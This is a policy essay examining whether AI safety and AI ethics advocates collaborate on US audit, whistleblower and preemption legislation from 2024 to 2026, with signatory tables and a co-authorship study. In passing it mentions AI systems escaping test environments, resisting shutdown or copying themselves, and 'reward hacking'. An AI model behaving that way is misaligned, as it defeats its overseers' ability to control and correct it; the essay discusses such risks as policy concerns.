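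Its companion, SB 813, creates a higher grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation. A state agency has until 2028 to write the criteria. These auditors may take payment from the company they assess, at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. But the company can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, a source of pressure that the Gujarat experiment removed.

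No company has to use either kind of auditor. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) says the law doesn't make an audit a condition of building or selling AI, and state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, called it a "voluntary flexible framework". According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers had tried to require audits in each of the three test cases. Drafts of SB 53 included an annual audit for frontier developers, and drafts of a 2025 chatbot law included one for companion chatbots, but both were dropped before the final text. A bill requiring audits of systems that make decisions about jobs, housing and other matters was still waiting for a vote in July 2026, as were new chatbot bills.

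Supporters of SB 813 came from both camps. They included the Alliance for Secure AI, which works on advanced AI, Oakland Privacy, and Eticas, which audits hiring tools and could expect more business from the bill. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, has a co-author on *Frontier AI Auditing*. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that auditors lacked standards, but it opposed the bill unless lawmakers changed it. It said a seven-person commission couldn't know enough to write those standards.

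The final law drops the commission in the June draft, which had one seat for civil society and another for workers. Instead, the agency runs working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies and "AI safety experts", and it consults consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate". The registry could help an applicant in case A by keeping out bad auditors, but the ethics camp has no guaranteed role in deciding what makes an auditor good.

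### Pledges by the companies

In June 2026 Anthropic published a proposal for federal rules that went further than any of these laws. An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would see its unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review noting any disagreements. The company could not restrict the review, even where it covered the company's own conduct, except to protect confidential details. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators. The proposal is close to what ethics advocates have asked for on publicity and payment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that the authorities should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing. But he did not include discrimination or self-harm among the four risks for evaluators to test, which were hacking, biological weapons, loss of control,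 and AI research that speeds up the other three.

On 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, without waiting for a law to require it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An embedded evaluator could see a case like C as it happened, which an annual auditor could not. But the evaluator would depend on the company for a desk, access and staff willing to talk. After OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR, other employees might hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, whatever the real reason for his dismissal.

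On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. External auditors who report to a board already check company accounts, and they protect the company and its investors before anyone else. Case C threatens the company and its investors too, since a break-in can lose a company customers and invite lawsuits. The accord does not cover a biased hiring model from a firm that did not sign it.

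So the binding law and the pledges mostly cover the kind of audit the safety camp wants, and New York City's weak ordinance remains the ethics camp's main achievement. A House bill on accredited auditors, introduced in July, also focuses on frontier developers.

### Do audits make companies look better than they are?

Some in the ethics camp doubt that audits are worth pursuing. The AI Now Institute argued in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) that audits risk strengthening the companies they examine and drawing attention away from structural remedies. Audits tend to treat bias as a fault that engineers can fix, so people ask how to improve a hiring model when they could be asking whether employers should use one at all. Companies that pass an audit can also use the result in their advertising.

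The first version of SB 813 posed this danger. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the law would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its product had a certificate. The injured man in case B would have had to overcome that presumption to win. The certificate, issued by a private body, would have worked against the person the audit was supposed to protect. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit, so the company can mention the audit but the court decides the case.

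Brundage and colleagues write that audits could help developers win government contracts, obtain insurance and defend themselves in court. They see these benefits as a reason for companies to take part, whereas AI Now would see them as the problem with audits.

Their reply to the larger charge is that auditing complements regulation but can't replace it, and that an audit is worth little without meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them. Raji and colleagues had said much the same from the ethics side. Auditors can add that the 2018 audit of facial analysis gave campaigners against police use of the technology some of their best material in arguing for a firm limit.

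This answers AI Now's point about audits in principle, but it matters what consequences a given law attaches to a bad result. New York City lets an employer publish a ratio of 0.47 and keep using the tool. Illinois can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but SB 315 doesn't let the auditor or the state stop a release because of a bad audit. Amodei's proposal would allow that for frontier models. Nobody has proposed a similar power to protect the applicants in case A, although discrimination against them has been illegal for decades and an auditor would only have to show that the firm had broken that law.

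## Did the agreement hold when bills were debated?

Signing an open letter commits an organisation to very little, but backing a bill usually means accepting parts of it that the organisation dislikes. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in California, New York and Washington wrote several bills that included some of the four procedural demands, so the two camps had to decide which compromises to accept. They rarely opposed each other outright. More often they took the same position separately, and on some bills one camp was enthusiastic while much of the other stayed quiet.

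### SB 1047 combined procedure with liability

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, contained three of the four demands. Its final text would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, also went beyond procedure by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut their models down. The attorney general could have sued companies that failed to comply.

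The bill's sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice (now Encode AI), and Economic Security California Action. The last of these campaigns on incomes and corporate power, so the coalition already reached beyond the safety camp. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women.

The opponents included OpenAI and Meta, but also academics with no product to protect. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the bill would hurt open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer can't control what strangers do with their copies, so she feared that liability would lead companies to stop releasing such models. Newsom later chose her as one of the three scholars to lead the California Report. Mozilla and Hugging Face, whose executives had signed the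 safe harbor letter that spring, also wrote to Wiener about the bill's effect on open models.

In Context Fund's *Alternative to SB 1047*, a letter of April 2024, the investor Chris Lengerich told Wiener to scrap the bill and put the request in the researchers' safe harbor letter into law, "nothing more". He objected that the bill combined a research body, a standards agency and a prosecutor with no checks between them. He argued that the market and the scientific community could hold companies to account once researchers had legal protection and access. He also suggested that the state might later require large models to publish their benchmark results.

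Wiener dropped the planned agency that August, so Lengerich's complaint about its powers had some force. But Lengerich's alternative was much weaker than the bill, because a safe harbor doesn't require a company to act on what researchers find. He belonged to neither camp and spoke only for himself. The researchers behind the letter had asked for access without offering to give up other rules in return.

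### The moratorium that almost everyone opposed

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium was an extreme form of preemption, in which a federal rule displaces state laws. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have put essentially nothing in place of the state and local laws. It threatened New York City's bias audits, state rules on chatbots and the new bills on frontier models, so people worried about any of the three test cases had a reason to object.

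Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised a letter against the moratorium, signed by more than 100 organisations, including the Southern Poverty Law Center and the union of Google workers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit close to the safety camp, ran its own campaign. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also opposed the moratorium, though he wanted a federal transparency standard. These efforts were mostly parallel, and the camps had little to disagree about because nobody had offered either of them anything in exchange.

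The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium, Broadband Breakfast reports. The opposition was less united than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Republican governors and state attorneys general had also objected to losing their powers, and few of them shared either camp's programme on AI.

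Supporters of preemption soon tried again, but their attempt to add it to the annual defence bill failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

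### Who signed the whistleblower letter?

In June 2025, while the Senate was still considering the moratorium, 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in support of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee published their names. The table sorts the groups by their main work, though this is a matter of judgement because several would fit in more than one row.

| Main work | Signatories |
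|---|---|
| AI safety and frontier AI policy | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI, Secure AI Project |
| Civil liberties, consumer rights and the power of technology companies | Center for Democracy & Technology, Demand Progress, National Consumers League, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project |
| Workers' rights | National Employment Law Project, Working Partnerships USA |
| Whistleblowing and fraud | National Whistleblower Center, Government Accountability Project, Psst.org, The Anti-Fraud Coalition, The Signals Network |
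| Young people and the effects of technology on its users | Center for Humane Technology, Center for Youth and AI, Design It For Us Coalition, NoSo November, Young People's Alliance |
| Hard to place | CoFund, National Decency Coalition |

Only three of the 22 groups work mainly on AI safety, and none is an AI ethics research institute. DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League are absent, as are the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. Groups concerned with present harms outnumber the safety groups, but most of them came to AI from consumer, youth or employment policy.

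The signatories gave reasons from both AI safety and AI ethics. They mentioned engineers who had exposed powerful models that lacked proper safeguards, and former staff who had revealed how technology harms young people. They wrote that many of these disclosures were about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

The letter is the clearest case of the two sides asking for a law together rather than supporting it separately. It was easy to sign because the bill protects reports about many kinds of danger and leaves state laws in place, so no signatory had to give up anything for another's benefit.

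### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, dropped the most disputed parts of SB 1047, including the duty of care and the shutdown requirement. Encode AI and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified support, endorsed SB 53. Because the new bill created no new liability for harm, academics who released open-weight models had much less to fear from it.

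This time the groups disagreed over late amendments that narrowed the whistleblower protections. Encode AI defended the amendments, while The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy regretted them. Encode AI could accept the change and still get most of what the safety camp wanted. The amendments removed a protection that earlier drafts would have given an employee who wanted to report a chatbot like the one in case B, at least if the danger was serious enough to qualify. The public record doesn't show whether the sponsors traded the amendments for industry support.

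In December 2025, more than 150 parents wrote to New York Governor Kathy Hochul, urging her to sign the RAISE Act without weakening it. Some had lost children after harm they blamed on chatbots or social media. They supported the act even though it deals mainly with catastrophic risk and would have done little about the harm these families had suffered. Hochul signed it after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to SB 53.

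RAISE had a well-funded opponent in Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote the act, when he ran for Congress. But Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated over the New York and Illinois laws and helped shape them before they passed, according to the journalist Rebecca Kern in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states with matching laws could set a national standard before Congress did.

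### Audits in exchange for state laws

On 4 June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered a more tempting bargain in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they published for comment before introducing it as a bill. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and submit to an audit twice a year. In return, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

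The two camps stood to gain and lose different things under the draft. It would have given the safety camp a national audit regime with a regulator to license the auditors. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would displace laws including AB 2013, California's training-data law, and that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". AB 2013 is closer than the frontier laws to what DAIR had asked for.

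Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who works mainly on catastrophic risk, thought the draft would displace far more. It exempted state laws on the use of AI, but he expected courts to look at what a law does in practice. His example is a California ban on selling certain meat, which the Supreme Court struck down because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law already did. Similarly, if a company could meet a state's chatbot rules only by changing how it trains the model, a court could treat those rules as regulating development. Bullock thought the draft might therefore displace many state laws on chatbots and children. He was almost certain that it would displace Colorado's law on automated decisions, which matters for a hiring model like the one in case A.

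Both camps rejected the bargain. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said it didn't justify overriding state safeguards. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* (2026) reports a similar objection from Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. She said she would welcome serious regulation of dangerous AI, but not if it restricted states' power to protect workers.

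Two weeks later Demand Progress sent congressional leaders a letter from more than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America. *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (Demand Progress, 2026) quotes the groups' argument that the states were the only enforcers protecting the public from AI, and that the patchwork of conflicting laws the industry feared had not appeared. None of the signatories it names is mainly an AI safety group.

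The camps also acted together. ARI hosted a press conference against the draft, where Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, called the preemption "incredibly broad". Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) also quotes Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a civil rights coalition, and appears to place her among the speakers. She said that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable" and warned that faulty systems could shut people out of jobs and housing. ARI then released a letter from more than 200 state lawmakers, who objected that the draft could strike down laws on discrimination, privacy and child abuse images.

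Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said the draft had met "intense" opposition from the civil rights, labour and AI safety communities, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. He named the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and unions of teachers and flight attendants. The House Democrats' commission on AI also refused to support the draft, saying many of the organisations it had consulted felt the same way.

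Bullock's reasons limit how far this can be read as loyalty between the camps. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought that passing it would do more harm than good. He was partly protecting his own cause, because the draft would have blocked stronger state safety laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He also thought it made no political sense to override popular child safety laws with a bill that had nothing on child safety. He wrote that most of the AI safety community would probably support the bill, or at least stop opposing it, if it preempted only the state laws that it replaced.

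### The FRONTIER Act tested Bullock's prediction

The FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 House bill on accredited auditors, is the reworked safety part of the Great American AI Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from that larger draft. Trahan and Obernolte split up the draft instead of introducing it as a single bill, because as many as eight committees would have had to consider it. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), while the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

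The new bill narrowed the preemption. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and regulate the use of AI, including in employment. The bill also went beyond procedure by letting the government restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026).

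Safety groups became more supportive within days. In *What They're Saying*, published by Lori Trahan's office, Bullock calls the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode AI's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said it was meaningfully better than the draft. The auditing nonprofit AVERI called it the strongest federal proposal so far, but still wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready.

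Trahan's office described the bill's supporters as a "broad coalition". It quoted nine organisations, nearly all of which work on AI policy or AI auditing, and no union or civil rights group. The office chose whom to quote, so this doesn't prove that such groups opposed the bill. But narrower preemption resolved only one of Montoya-Boyer's complaints. The bill would leave state discrimination laws alone, and it still contained no civil rights protections of its own. A separate federal bill would protect people from algorithmic bias and let them sue. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed that bill in June as introduced, with no further progress.

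Public Knowledge, a consumer group, is the best evidence that the narrower bill could win support outside the safety camp. It had opposed the June draft because the preemption reached too far. After the change, it endorsed the FRONTIER Act and argued that the most powerful models needed binding rules at every stage from development to widespread use, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Lori Trahan's office. The group was now supporting a law about risks outside its usual consumer work.

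Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less satisfied than the other safety groups. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson points out that the preemption would begin at once and never expire, although the market for auditors would take years to set up. He also fears that loose drafting could override state laws that protect patients and consumers from unsafe AI. So a group close to the safety camp was still defending protections that mattered more to others.

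The bill also gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had included some protection, though Bullock thought it added little because it covered only reports of broken federal laws. Obernolte sponsors the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, yet the bill he wrote with Trahan left whistleblower protection out. The leading federal proposal of 2026 therefore lacked a protection that the broadest joint letter of 2025 had called for.

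On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan outlined another version that would set a federal floor, overriding only state laws weaker than the bill. Lau and colleagues report that she may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. A floor would remove most of the bargain that divided opinion in the summer, because the safety camp could have federal audits without anyone losing a stronger state law. It would also remove much of what the industry hoped to gain. At a debate on 1 December, Alan Butler of EPIC said that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, and that he did not expect a law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

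### Did a common opponent unite them?

One could explain much of this record without a shared programme. The camps cooperated most closely when Congress threatened state laws they valued, but they were defending different laws. The state lawmakers' letter that ARI released reads like a list of these laws, from copyright to privacy. A group that cared only about hiring discrimination and a group that cared only about catastrophe would both have opposed the June draft.

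The two camps drifted apart somewhat as the threat they shared shrank, as would be expected if that threat had been holding them together. When Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the preemption to frontier safety rules, most of the safety groups moved towards support, while unions and civil rights groups were not among the bill's public supporters. The change took only seven weeks, and nobody in either camp had changed their mind about which risks mattered.

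Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September that both the large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, according to Saxena. If OpenAI, Anthropic and their critics can all support an audit law, the critics' agreement on such procedures doesn't show that they are allies.

But the opponent often opposed the procedures themselves. In Utah, the Republican lawmaker Doug Fiefia proposed a bill in 2026 that would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect children who use their chatbots. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The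 bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. For people who wanted such laws, opposing federal preemption was largely the same as supporting the procedures.

A common opponent doesn't fully explain the agreement either. Signing the whistleblower letter did not depend on opposing a rival bill. Public Knowledge endorsed the FRONTIER Act after its main objection had been resolved, when it could have just stopped objecting. Economic Security California Action sponsored a second safety bill after the first one failed. In these cases, people outside the safety camp publicly supported laws written mainly for its concerns. The reverse is harder to find in these debates. ARI defended state laws on discrimination when Congress threatened them, but none of the bills that the safety groups sponsored would have required the firm in case A to publish its error rates.

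## Do the same people and organisations keep working together?

Two groups can support the same bill for a few months and then have nothing more to do with each other. In a lasting alliance, the same organisations would campaign together for years on different bills. They would share staff, money or institutions, so they would lose something by falling out. Each camp would also sometimes help when only the other's priority was at stake. For example, the Center for AI Safety might campaign for the rejected applicants in case A, or DAIR for tighter control of the model in case C.

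Signature lists are the easiest evidence of collaboration to check. The Right to Warn letter came from the safety camp, and the safe harbor letter came mostly from people in neither camp, so broader statements about AI are a better place to look for safety and ethics advocates signing together.

### Four statements in three years

In June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, the academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing (FAccT) published a short statement on the harms of AI. Its signatories mentioned biased algorithms that deny people health care and language models that worsen misinformation, and told policymakers that the tools to deal with such harms already existed. VentureBeat contrasted the statement with that spring's letters about pausing AI development and the risk of extinction. Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and Sarah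 Myers West signed it.

But the list, which grew to more than 250 names, also includes people from the safety camp, such as Andrew Critch, David Krueger, Roman Yampolskiy, and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had called the divide a mistake in 2019, signed too. The text was about the other camp's concerns, but it was easy to support because it criticised nobody and welcomed the "growing calls" for AI that protects the public.

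The nearest thing to a joint platform is *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), published in May 2024 by Encode Justice, the youth group now called Encode AI. It sets out what the group wanted world leaders to do by the end of the decade, a list of 22 goals according to the South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed the pause letter, and Margaret Mitchell, one of the four researchers who had denounced it. Daniel Kokotajlo signed too, as did Maya Wiley, who led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. One page of the signatory list published by Encode Justice includes both Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety.

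*AI 2030* deals with all three test cases. Revanur and her co-authors wanted governments to require public impact assessments and independent audits of systems that affect people's rights, with results broken down by race, gender and class. This would have helped the applicants in case A. They worried about lonely young people who turn to chatbots in a crisis, as the man in case B did. They also warned of rogue systems that attack critical infrastructure, and asked for evaluations of the most advanced models. Because the paper included all of these demands, people could sign it without giving up any of their own.

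The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* describes the broadcasters' inclusion as an attempt to appeal to Donald Trump's movement. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told CBS that in the past it had "mostly been the nerds versus the nerds". By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō.

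In March 2026 the institute published a longer text with 33 principles, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the coalition wrote it in several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Its early supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and several religious groups.

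The table shows which of the four procedural demands each statement contains.

| Statement | Disclosure | Whistleblower protection | Researcher access | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT, 2023 | None | None | None | Mentions research on how to audit AI |
| *AI 2030*, 2024 | Labels on AI output; public impact assessments | None | None | Independent audits, including for fairness |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | None | None | None | None |
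| Pro-Human, 2026 | Honest accounts of what systems can do; a way to find out why a system caused harm | None | None | Independent oversight with the power to prohibit |

None of the four includes a demand for whistleblower protection or researcher access, though some of the organisers supported such demands elsewhere. A few weeks after *AI 2030*, its lead author, Sneha Revanur, complained in Time that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had reportedly not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their latest models before release. People from both camps signed general statements about the direction of AI, but demands for such procedures appeared in narrower letters with other signatories.

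### Which organisations come back?

Individuals sign for themselves, so a list of organisations is better evidence of an alliance than a list of individual signatories. The ethics camp formed its own coalition in July 2025, when more than 90 groups launched the People's AI Action Plan. The AI Now Institute announced the plan as a direct counterweight to the AI plan Trump was about to publish. The coalition's members work on labour, civil rights, consumer protection, immigration and the environment, and they want affected communities to have a say in how institutions use AI, including the option of never using some kinds.

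The next table compares some of the organisations on three lists: the letter supporting the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the People's AI Action Plan, and the endorsers of the Pro-Human Declaration as of about April 2026, listed with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026).

| Organisations | Whistleblower letter, June 2025 | People's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Pro-Human Declaration, March 2026 |
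|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress (or its education fund), Tech Oversight Project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American Federation of Teachers, California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, Economic Security Project, Open MIC, Public Citizen, Tech Justice Law Project, TechEquity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Center for Humane Technology, Design It For Us, Encode, Psst.org, Young People's Alliance | Yes | No | Yes |
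| Center for Democracy & Technology, National Employment Law Project, Public Knowledge, Working Partnerships USA | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR, Data & Society, Electronic Privacy Information Center | No | Yes | No |
| Alliance for Secure AI, ControlAI, Future of Life Institute, PauseAI | No | No | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety | No | No | No, though several of its staff signed |

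Only two organisations are on all three lists, and both campaign against the power of large technology companies. Nine joined both the People's AI Action Plan and the Pro-Human Declaration. They include a teachers' union, consumer advocates and groups that work on economic inequality, but no AI ethics research institute or AI safety organisation. AI safety and AI ethics advocates are therefore connected mostly through other groups.

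The Economic Security Project is the most persistent of these, having worked with people in both camps over several years. Its California branch co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025 and joined the People's AI Action Plan. The national organisation signed both the plan and the declaration. Ekō also worked with both camps, on a smaller scale, when it joined the ethics-led coalition and collected signatures for the ban on superintelligence.

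DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, the research institutes at the centre of the ethics camp, are missing from that spring's list of organisations endorsing the declaration. None of the four researchers who answered the pause letter is among the individual endorsers. Of the people who signed the ethics camp's FAccT statement in 2023, Krueger, Yampolskiy, David Manheim and Dylan Hadfield-Menell also signed the declaration, and all four work on AI safety. Gebru, Buolamwini and Myers West did not sign the 2026 declaration.

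Exceptions include Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now leads the Signal Foundation, and Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who advised Frances Haugen and represented the Right to Warn group. Both endorsed the declaration.

Political strategy may explain some of the absences. The Future of Life Institute was trying to win over Trump's supporters, while the AI Now Institute and its partners were organising against Trump's AI policy. Dawn reported that Tegmark found the breadth of the declaration's coalition remarkable at a time of deep polarisation. An organisation that defends immigrants might decline to sign because Steve Bannon had signed. The older quarrel also matters, since the four researchers had accused the Future of Life Institute of longtermism and hype in 2023, and a ban on superintelligence assumes that someone might build it.

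The main safety organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Center for AI Safety, are also not members of the People's AI Action Plan, although little in its announcement conflicts with their aims. The announcement describes AI in schools, workplaces, hospitals and policing, where harm is already happening, and doesn't mention loss of control. By not joining, these organisations passed up a chance to support a campaign that served only the ethics camp's priorities.

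### What does the Pro-Human Declaration ask for?

The declaration has no principle on whistleblowers or on access for outside researchers, though some principles come close. Before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that people may not be able to control, "Independent Oversight" requires a review by a body that can prohibit the system. "Capability Honesty" requires companies to describe accurately what their systems can and can't do. A whistleblower or an outside tester could help to enforce either rule, but the declaration offers them no protection.

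For case B, the declaration would require companies to test before release whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts or make a crisis worse. For case C, it would require an off-switch and forbid designs that can resist shutdown or copy themselves. None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, so only general ones apply to case A. Under "Failure Transparency", people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm and who is responsible. This would help an applicant who already suspected the hiring model, but it wouldn't require the firm to look for a pattern that no single applicant can see.

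The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the American union federation, noticed part of this gap. It endorsed the declaration with a supplementary statement, in which it warned of "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes" and asked policymakers to protect workers' civil rights, strengthen collective bargaining and require transparency in how AI is used. AI ethics advocates would have raised the same concern, but the other signatories did not have to accept the supplementary statement.

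Even the main text binds its signatories only loosely. In the version dated to the New Orleans meeting, the Future of Life Institute explains that signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles. Project Liberty Institute, which works on giving people more control of their data, endorsed the declaration but wrote that some liability provisions still needed elaboration. More than 900 individuals and 313 organisations have signed, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Broad wording makes such numbers possible, but it also means that a signature doesn't show what an organisation would do if a bill protected the man in case B and left out the applicants in case A.

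### Shared institutions, staff and money

Whistleblower organisations come closest to serving both camps. Psst.org and The Signals Network both signed the June 2025 whistleblower letter. Psst.org also signed the Pro-Human Declaration, which its executive director and one of its founders endorsed personally. An engineer who discovers that her company's hiring model discriminates needs much the same help, starting with a lawyer, as one who sees a frontier model escape its test environment, and they don't have to agree about which danger is worse. But neither camp founded these groups to work with the other, and the groups would keep helping insiders even if the two camps stopped working together.

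Encode comes closest to being a joint institution of AI safety and AI ethics advocates. Revanur described it in Time as a movement for "safe and equitable AI", and its 2024 platform gave as much space to discrimination as to catastrophe. It has also worked with the Future of Life Institute more than once. In an earlier joint letter on licensing, the two called for American policies to address "both present harms and emerging threats", according to the institute's list of open letters. Since then, Encode's main legislative work has been on frontier models, through SB 1047 and SB 53.

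Academics have built joint forums too. After the FAccT statement, Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who had signed it, quoted the view of a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members, who came from different disciplines and sectors, agreed that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserved urgent attention. More recently, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has included both camps' concerns in its name. Roytburg and Miller, who wrote their study with its members in mind, call its founding an act of unification, but note that its call for papers still sorts safety and ethics into separate tracks.

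Funding is harder to trace from public statements. Three senior people from Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation set up by the founder of eBay, endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration, including its chief executive, Mike Kubzansky. A funder that supported groups in both camps could create a stronger tie between them than a letter does, but a list of endorsers doesn't show who receives its grants. The largest sum in Hardin's account involves a single organisation, the Future of Life Institute, which planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising for AI regulation in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

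The institute has also taken up some present-day harms. In March 2026 it announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This work would help people like the man in case B, but both camps already cared about his case, so it is weaker evidence of an alliance than similar work for the applicants in case A would be.

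### Who writes papers together?

Roytburg and Miller measured the divide among researchers by examining who had written papers together. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They then used two steps to identify the papers on AI safety or AI ethics.

First, the researchers wrote lists of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "racial bias" and "surveillance technology". They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword. In a trial on papers they had labelled by hand, the false positive rate was 56 percent for the ethics keywords and 41 percent for the safety keywords, so they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and reject papers mainly about something else. Two people checked 120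 of its decisions, and each agreed with more than 90 percent of them. After this filtering, 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors remained.

Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by all the keywords it matched. Papers that scored 1 counted as pure safety, those that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. For example, a paper on red teaming a hiring model that matched "red teaming", "racial bias" and "algorithmic audit" would score one third and count as mixed. The two fields were almost equal in size, with 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers, and only 609 papers, or 9.5 percent, were mixed.

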